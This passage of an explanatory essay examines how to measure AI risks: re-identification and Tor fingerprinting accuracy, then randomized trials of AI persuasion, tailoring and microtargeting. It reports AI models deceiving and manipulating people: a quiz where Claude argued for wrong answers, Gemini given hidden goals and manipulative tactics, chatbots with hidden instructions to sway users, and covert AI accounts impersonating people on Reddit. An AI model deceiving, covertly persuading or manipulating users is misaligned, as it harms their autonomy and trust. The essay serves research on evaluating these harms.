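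A small test may also not show how quickly a system's success falls as the number of candidates grows. Rocher and colleagues compared a face recognition system with a method that identifies authors by their writing, and found that the two did about equally well among 100 people. According to the law, the writing method's success falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, while the face recognition system would still identify 62% of people from a single photograph among 7.53 billion. The success of a system that looks for hometowns, jobs and pets in people's posts could follow either pattern.

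Studies of other personal data show the same variety:

- *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) reports that five randomly chosen phone apps identified 46% of people among one million, but only 32% among 3.5 million.
- In *Expanding the attack surface*, accuracy on location and shopping data fell slowly and followed a curve rather than a straight line.
- Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known places and times would single out 93% of people among 60 million. The lowest figure they could guarantee was 22%.

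Extrapolation also assumes that the additional candidates are like the existing ones. A pool of a million people would probably have to include many who don't post on Hacker News. If few of them worked in technology, the system could rule them out easily, but a million more programmers would be much harder to tell apart.

The system's design can also affect how recall changes as the number of candidates grows. In the Reddit test, a language model examined only the 15 candidates with the most similar summaries. The right one was among these for about 80% of queries, so recall could not exceed that. With a million candidates, 100 times as many people would compete for the same 15 places. An attacker could have the model examine more candidates, but this would cost more.

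In an open world, the pool grows and π falls at the same time. Lermen and colleagues varied the pool size only at π = 1, and varied π only with 10,000 candidates. But a larger pool should also raise the FPIR, because a query without a match is more likely to resemble someone in it. If the system in the worked example searched a pool 100 times larger, and false matches increased in proportion, its FPIR would rise from 0.001 to about 0.1. At π = 0.1, its precision would fall from 97% to 33%, even if its recall stayed the same.

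### An older case: recognising websites through Tor

Privacy researchers had much the same argument about Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit. Tor sends encrypted traffic through three relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers. The entry relay can see who the user is but not where the traffic is going, and the exit relay can see the destination but not the user. In website fingerprinting, someone watching the traffic near the user's end tries to recognise the website from patterns in the encrypted data, such as the order and direction of the packets.

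The observer has a list of monitored sites, which are the candidates, and each visit is a query. In a closed world, users only visit monitored sites. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* explains that this assumption is meant to simulate people who use Tor only for a small set of censored pages. In an open world, users can go anywhere, and π is the share of visits that go to a monitored site. Researchers watching the user's end can't see the destination either, so they have usually made labels by loading the pages themselves with an automated browser.

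An early closed-world attack on Tor recognised only 3% of visits among 775 pages, but later ones exceeded 90% among 100 pages. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) showed how much these results depended on laboratory conditions. When a second page was loading in another tab, accuracy fell from 77% to under 10%. Training the classifier in Leuven and testing it in New York reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%, although between Singapore and New York it fell only from 76% to 69%. Because web pages change, a classifier's accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days.

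They also tested the classifier in an open world, with four popular home pages as the monitored sites and about 35,000 other pages. It recognised 80% of visits to the monitored pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of visits to the others. Its accuracy was over 90%, but if users are equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, π is 4/30,000 and precision is 0.4%, or one correct alarm in 250.

People don't choose pages at random, so Juarez and colleagues also estimated π from the browsing records of 80 paid users. About 3.5% of these users' visits went to the four home pages, which gives a precision of 53%. Four less popular pages received 0.5% of visits, for which the formula gives a precision of about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, apparently by mistake.) The same classifier can thus have a precision of 0.4%, 13% or 53%, depending only on which pages people are assumed to visit.

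In another experiment, they gave a classifier trained on 100 popular sites a selection of pages that three of the users had visited. It could not output "unknown", so it assigned one of its 100 sites to every page, including many it had not been trained on. Rejecting low-confidence answers removed over 63% of false positives in their tests, but they did not consider the problem solved.

### Measurements on real Tor traffic

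Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, got natural labels from an exit relay, which can see the domain of each site. They ran a relay and used real visits to train and test a classifier. To protect users, they replaced the names of the sites with codes and later destroyed the key. In one week of July 2020, they observed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites.

The classifier was over 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80% accurate with 25 and about 60% with 100. A separate experiment compared training on real visits with training on automated ones. It used average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Average precision was 0.52 after training on real visits and 0.03 after training on automated ones. The 0.52 was the best result from ten different sets of five sites, and the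 sixth-best set reached only 0.02.

An average over many sites can also hide poor performance on most of them. Accuracy was again about 60% on a group of 307 sites ranging from popular to obscure, but the classifier missed over three quarters of the visits to 262 of them. One site raised the average because it had over 15,000 visits and the classifier recognised almost all of them. Cherubin and colleagues suspect those visits were automatic update checks by the Tor browser.

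They concluded that attackers probably can't monitor more than a small set of sites. They had destroyed their models, so nobody could repeat the measurement. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) later presented the first dataset of real Tor traffic for this kind of research.

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) argues that the earlier conclusion was too pessimistic. An exit relay reveals only the domain, so all pages of a site get the same label even if their traffic looks different. A real attacker could avoid this by training on their own visits to specific pages. The researchers ran an entry relay to collect real users' traffic, without knowing or trying to infer its destinations, and combined it with automated visits to 103 monitored pages.

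With ten visits by real users for every monitored one, the best classifier had 92.2% recall and 95.6% precision, even though its training data for the monitored pages came from a computer in Australia and the test visits came from Canada. Two newer classifiers had been slightly better on laboratory data, but their recall fell from 95.8% to 3.1% and from 93.1% to 0.4%, probably because they rely more on the timing of the traffic, which differs between networks.

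Shadbeh and colleagues calculate precision with the same formula as Lermen and colleagues, except that they replace π with r, the number of other visits for each monitored one:

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

WPR corresponds to the FMR, and FPR corresponds to the FPIR. They also replace the observed false positive rate with the upper end of a confidence interval when a classifier makes fewer than ten false positives. For zero false positives in 5,000 queries, the upper end is about 0.0008. Under this rule, the precision of Lermen and colleagues' system at π = 0.0001 and 9% recall would be about 1% instead of 90%.

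The new test is more realistic than the laboratory ones, but only the false positives come from real people's connections. The 92.2% recall comes from scripted visits by the researchers' own computers. The researchers also discarded about 99% of the real connections, mostly because those connections carried too little data to be visits to a monitored page, though an attacker could do the same.

The ratio of ten to one is also far too favourable for these pages. Shadbeh and colleagues chose pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, because the test would count a correct answer as a false positive if a real user opened a monitored page. They estimate that at most one random visit in 10,000 would go to any of them. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.34%. With 10,000 other visits for each monitored one, the same threshold would give a precision of under 3%. A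 stricter threshold would raise precision but lower recall. Precision would also be higher if there were good reason to suspect a particular user of visiting one of the pages, because π would be much higher for that user than for the public.

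## Persuasion as a difference between two outcomes

The identification tests score one case at a time, because a name is right or wrong and two accounts either belong to the same person or don't. Evaluators can't label a single person "persuaded" this way, because they can't see what that person would have thought without the message.

### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the person's attitude if they receive the message, and Y(0) is their attitude at the same moment if they don't.

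individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Suppose four people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. We know the true effect of persuasion on each person only because the example is made up.

| Person | Without the message | With the message | True effect | Group | Rating the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 40 | 0 | Message | 40 |
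| Ben | 30 | 60 | +30 | No message | 30 |
| Chloe | 70 | 60 | −10 | Message | 60 |
| Dev | 50 | 70 | +20 | No message | 50 |
| Average | 47.5 | 57.5 | +10 | | 50 with the message, 40 without |

The researcher sees only the last two columns. The two people who read the message average 50 and the two who didn't average 40, so the estimated effect is 10 points, which matches the true average. But the message persuaded neither of its readers. Ana's view didn't change, and Chloe's moved further from the message's position. Ben and Dev, whom it would have persuaded, never saw it.

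With four people, there are six ways to choose two readers, and the estimates range from −10 to +30 depending on the draw. But the six estimates average exactly 10, and in a trial with thousands of people nearly every draw comes close to the true average. Researchers can therefore treat a difference between randomly assigned groups as an effect plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

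Asking each person for a rating before and after the message doesn't reveal individual effects either. Ratings also change because of the news, second thoughts or careless clicks, even in the control group.

An average also gives little information about how many people changed their views. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the message group support a policy, the message persuaded at least 10% of people, but it could have persuaded as many as 50% if it also put off the 40% who would otherwise have supported the policy. On a 0–100 scale, an average shift of 10 points might mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot, which are very different results for a harmful message.

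### What the control group receives

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The trial covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

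Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The conversation was 3.6 points, or 52%, more persuasive than the message, so the message alone must have had an effect of about 7 points. The conversation's effect was therefore 10.5 points compared with no persuasion and 3.6 points compared with the message. The 10.5-point figure applies to people whom no campaign would otherwise have reached, and the 3.6-point figure applies to people who would have received a written message anyway.

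The comparison can also be with a human persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them a further 4.6 points. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed in a further test, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received coaching, so its advantage depended on how much it could write.

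*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI with people, using 900 participants in short debates where some debaters had personal details about their opponent. In its best-known result, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. That figure restates an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644), so it is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 26% to 161%. An *Author Correction* (2026) added that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal details was not statistically significant.

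In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. But the figures for adverts come from studies of other voters and elections, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

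In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions. The control group read persuasive material instead, turning over cards with one-sided arguments.

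This design measures how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does. In the investment task, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. In the supplement task, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. This doesn't show that the model discouraged them, because the supplement cards, which claimed to be reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well. Without a group that saw neither the cards nor the model, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from a weak model and how much from strong cards.

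Akbulut and colleagues also count "belief flips", in which a participant crosses the midpoint of the scale to the side that the model or the cards supported. Some card readers flipped too, so a flip alone doesn't show that the model persuaded that individual. The researchers therefore report how the odds of a flip differed between groups.

### Quiz questions with right answers

Questions of political opinion have no correct answer, so a shift in opinion can't show whether the AI misled anyone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a quiz. Each of the 888 participants answered ten two-option questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader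 to argue for the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude's misleading arguments lowered that by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as misleading arguments written by humans did. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, accuracy fell by 17.5 points.

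Quiz takers chose the wrong answer that Claude argued for 45.7% of the time, while the group that worked alone made mistakes on 29.8% of questions. About two thirds of the wrong answers would therefore probably have occurred without Claude. An evaluator who lacked this comparison might have reported that nearly half of the deceptions succeeded. Even with an answer key for every question, the researchers can't tell which mistakes Claude caused.

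The loss might be larger with a deceiver who lied less often. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by one point with each question. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. They had many chances to catch Claude because the trial made it mislead them on about half of the questions. A fraudster could give good advice for weeks before telling an important lie. But few people hold firm beliefs about trivia, and talking someone out of a belief they care about may be harder.

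### Attitudes and actions

Much of the worry about persuasion concerns what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to an AI. Participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral one in the first study and by 19.7 in the second.

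The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second study it was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, and noise in the estimated effects pulls the correlation towards zero.

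Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased petition signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. Changing minds and getting people to act therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. An evaluation that measures only attitudes could pick the wrong model as the most dangerous for fraud, which requires the victim to act.

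In the contest with human persuaders, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. DeepMind used invented organisations, which participants couldn't look up because the rules forbade them to leave the browser window. They believed they were giving up part of a real bonus, but the sums were small because the bonus was at most £3.

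### How long the effect lasts

An early sign that AI conversations can have lasting effects came from Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024. In their trial, GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief was still lower two months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations over nine trials of this kind. (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person.)

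*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to new theories while events were still developing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used it to test the opposite effect and found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at this, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try.

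In other trials, the effect had shrunk by the time researchers checked again, usually by more than half:

| Trial | Topic | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Elections | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | British politics | 5–10 months | 14% |
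| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | British politics | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity test, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and found no remaining effect on donations.

The right time to measure persuasion depends on the harm. For a campaign that starts a year before an election, the effect after ten months matters more than the immediate one. For a fraud that depends on the victim making a bank transfer the same afternoon, only the effect that afternoon matters.

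Measuring how long people go on believing a harmful falsehood is also ethically difficult. A researcher who has misled people should correct the falsehood soon afterwards, which ends the measurement. DeepMind's participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz before they finished. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the effect of the AI's conspiracy arguments. That finding makes such trials easier to justify, but because participants have to be corrected, evidence about lasting effects comes mainly from studies of political opinions and debunking, where researchers don't have to undo the change.

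### Answering to please the researcher

Participants may work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Persuasion trials seem especially vulnerable because their purpose is often obvious. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. After ten minutes with a polite, well-informed chatbot, a participant may move the slider a little out of courtesy.

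Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five well-known designs with over 12,000 people and telling a random selection what the researchers expected. The information didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't reliably change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports similar results for experienced members of a paid online panel. It notes that earlier studies consistently found demand effects only in small groups of students tested in person, and when the hints were especially obvious.

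The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises a less comforting explanation. People who skim a survey may never notice the hint about what the researchers want, so they can't act on it. Participants in AI persuasion studies do pay attention. In the 2025 trials, they could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns. Results from inattentive survey takers may therefore give false reassurance about people who have just had a long conversation.

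De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose deliberately encouraging participants to please the researcher, to measure how much this can change their answers. A researcher could tell one group that the research team hopes for high ratings and another that it hopes for low ones. If these hints move the ratings by only two points in either direction, courtesy is unlikely to explain a 12-point effect. None of the persuasion trials described here reports such a test, though adding one would take few extra resources.

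Some researchers look for people who tend to give answers that make them look good. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used official records to identify participants who falsely claimed to have voted in the 2024 American election. The treatment had nearly the same effect on them as on people who had reported their vote accurately, which suggests that a wish to look good didn't produce the result.

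Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers want to hear. I think they're right about the part of the effect that lasts. But the follow-up would have looked the same if 2 of the original 13 points were a real change of mind and the other 11 were courtesy. The results after one month are more informative, because they suggest that at least a third of the effect is real.

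### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Nearly all of these trials pay people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

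Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would have changed a vote on basic income by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the hidden arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to that chatbot, including them. To estimate the effect on people the arguments reached, the researchers divided it by the increase in the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side, which was 51 percentage points:

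0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through those arguments. It gives an average for a group that the researchers can't fully identify, because they can't tell which users of the ordinary chatbot would have received an argument.

Even among people it reached, hidden persuasion had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of that gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the hidden arguments' effect when some were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 trials, it would have been about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, or roughly twice the hidden effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

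They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. But trials with paid conversations measure how much an AI can change someone's mind once they are listening, while trials of ordinary use also reflect how often people listen at all. Paid conversations are better for comparing the abilities of two models because exposure is the same for everyone, but forecasting an election requires the result from ordinary use.

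Even this trial wasn't entirely natural. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and when too few people encountered the arguments, they added economic news and suggested topics. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

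### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they can award it a mark called a delta. Deltas are about the closest thing online to a natural label for persuasion, but they don't measure a treatment effect. Another reply might have changed the poster's mind an hour later, and some people may award a delta out of politeness.

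Researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum for a covert experiment that became public in April 2025. Their AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. One used only the post, another also used personal characteristics that a language model had guessed from the poster's history, and the third came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. Because all three groups received an AI reply, the experiment could show which kind worked best, but not what the posters would have thought without one.

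The experiment gained much realism because the posters cared enough about their opinions to write about them, weren't paid, and couldn't try to please researchers they didn't know about. But they had also asked strangers to change their minds, so the results might not apply to people less willing to listen.

The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". They also objected that the researchers had started personalising replies without another ethics review. They argued that more ethical methods existed, such as OpenAI's tests on a simulated version of the forum, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A statement in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* lists others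 wronged by the experiment, including the marginalized groups that the AI accounts impersonated and researchers who depend on public trust. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified this, that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that the findings would help platforms defend themselves against manipulation. A team member had checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised informing participants as much as possible, iAfrica reports. The committee's advice wasn't binding. The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts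 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers told the university they would not publish the results.

The defence of the covert experiment is strongest if no experiment with consent could have answered the question. Velez and colleagues later showed that an experiment can keep much of the realism with consent. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about or when it would appear. This doesn't fully reproduce an argument with an apparent stranger, and the warning may have weakened the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically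 biased. Still, slightly underestimating the effect seems better than deceiving people who never agreed to take part, especially since the covert experiment produced no published result that other researchers could check.

### Whether these trials measure a capacity for harm

DeepMind used its trials to assess harmful manipulation, but the participants consented, risked at most a small bonus and learned the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and they treat small changes in belief and spending as an indicator of larger risks. They also say that slight harm to each person could add up to serious harm across a society.

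Such an indicator is worth taking seriously. The quiz showed that an AI doesn't need a different skill to argue for something false, and the people who followed its bad advice earned less. Participants in the contest with human persuaders were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Consent may even make the measured effect too small, because participants who expect persuasion can be on their guard, while fraud victims usually aren't.

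The main objection to this approach is that changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm. Someone who supports a carbon tax after hearing accurate facts may just be better informed. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence. But their measure of success counts any change in the intended direction, whether manipulation or rational persuasion produced it. On public policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% without those instructions, yet it was about equally successful at changing people's beliefs.

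The 2025 trials on British politics raise the same difficulty. The models persuaded best when they offered the most factual claims, and 81% of their claims were accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information, so some of its success may have come from misleading people. But another model didn't become more persuasive when told to make things up. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of a 12-point shift in opinion whether it came mostly from education or deception.

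Low stakes are another problem. Most people would think harder about their savings than about a £1 bonus, and they might ask a relative or a bank first. They might also be more frightened, and fear can make people easier to exploit. A trial with £1 bonuses can't show which effect is larger.

I think the trials measure an ability that would be useful for causing harm, and the quiz comes closest to measuring harm itself, because the evaluator knows that each wrong answer leaves the person worse off. But the trials don't support estimates of how many people an AI could defraud or radicalise. DeepMind's results show that such findings carry over poorly even between similar experiments. Gemini was very effective on investments and much less so on supplements, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences.

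## Targeting: whether tailoring and choice of victim add harm

The persuasion trials measured how much a message or conversation moves people on average. A fraudster might use an AI system to beat that average by adapting the message to each recipient (tailoring) or by choosing whom to approach (selection). People often call both targeting, but a system can be good at one and useless at the other. For example, a fraudster who sends the same crude letter to a well-chosen list of recently bereaved people is relying on selection without any tailoring.

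The true answer in each case is a comparison:

tailoring gain = effect of the message made for this person − effect on the same person of a message not made for them

selection gain = average effect on the people the system chose − average effect on people picked at random

An attacker can tailor a message to a given person or select which people receive a given message. As with persuasion in general, evaluators can estimate the gain from tailoring only as an average over randomly assigned groups.

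### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Suppose a system writes one appeal for nurses and another for farmers, and the evaluator shows each appeal to a random half of the nurses and a random half of the farmers. These made-up numbers are the effects in points, compared with no message:

| Readers | Message for nurses | Message for farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 9 | 6 |
| Farmers | 7 | 6 |

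Nurses respond three points better to their own message than to the farmers'. Farmers also respond better to the nurses' message, by one point, so part of its advantage among nurses is that it's a better message. The effect of tailoring is the difference between the two differences, 3 − 1 = 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the message depends on who reads it. On average, readers with a matched message moved 7.5 points and readers with a mismatched one 6.5, a gap of one point, or half the interaction.

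The evaluator also needs a generic message, written for nobody in particular. Comparing matched messages with generic ones shows what a fraudster gains by collecting personal details. Comparing matched with mismatched messages shows whether those details matter at all, but it can overstate that gain, because a message written for someone else can be worse than a generic one. Readers may feel that the writer has misjudged them.

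The 64.4% from the debates by Salvi and colleagues measures neither, because the comparison there was with human debaters.

### Why tailoring takes so many people to measure

If an evaluator splits a trial's N people into two equal groups, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2σ/√N. An interaction involves four groups of N/4 people. Each group's average has an error variance of 4σ²/N, and the four variances add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is its square root, 4σ/√N.

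The error is twice as large, so measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the error has to be half as large again, which takes another four times as many:

4 × 4 = 16

For example, suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a message raises them by 8. A trial needs about 306 people for an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. It needs 4,900 to detect an interaction of 4 points, which means that matched messages beat mismatched ones by 2. It needs 19,600, split between two groups, to detect a one-point advantage of a matched message over a generic one.

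### Trials of political microtargeting

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used all three kinds of message. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four issues. For 64% of participants it used between one and nine of their true attributes, for 10% it used false ones, and for 16% it had no personal information. The remaining 10% read nothing. These are the effects in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

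| Issue | True attributes | False attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All issues | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, messages tailored to people's true attributes worked much better than messages tailored to false ones, but the generic message beat both. An evaluator who had not tested the generic message would have concluded that tailoring works.

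Across all four issues, tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reported significance test implies a range of about −3.6 to +0.9 points for the true gain from tailoring. The trial therefore makes a large gain from this kind of tailoring unlikely, but a small gain is still plausible.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe or reduce them to off-putting stereotypes. The tailoring may also have been too slight. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the result doesn't show that personalisation is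 ineffective.

Two later trials also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial on immigration and one on schools, each with over 1,800 people. The trials could reliably detect differences of two points or more, but the messages moved people by only about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring would therefore have had to increase a message's effect by at least half for the trials to detect it reliably.

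In the much larger 2025 trials on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising and found an average gain of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. This is small compared with the gains from further training of the model. It is also well within the range that the 2024 trial could not rule out, so it doesn't conflict with that trial's null result.

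### Why other studies find larger gains

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that this advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning. But both studies compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that a better opinion of a message doesn't necessarily bring a change in attitude.

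Changing people's attitudes may not change their decisions either. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which the conversational cues that changed how much people were persuaded had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the assistant.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured both ratings and donations. Each participant saw six charity appeals, three by people and three by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. From each source, one appeal matched the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, one was generic, and one matched a person with the opposite traits. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man got an appeal aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

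In the first study, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. But readers didn't rate the personalised appeals as significantly more persuasive than the generic ones, whether a person or GPT-4.5 had written them. Money given to one charity was also no longer available for the other five, so part of the gain may be donations moved from one charity to another.

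The gap between matched and mismatched messages also depends on how the mismatched ones are chosen. Reversing every attribute should produce a larger gap than changing a few at random, even though the matched messages are no better.

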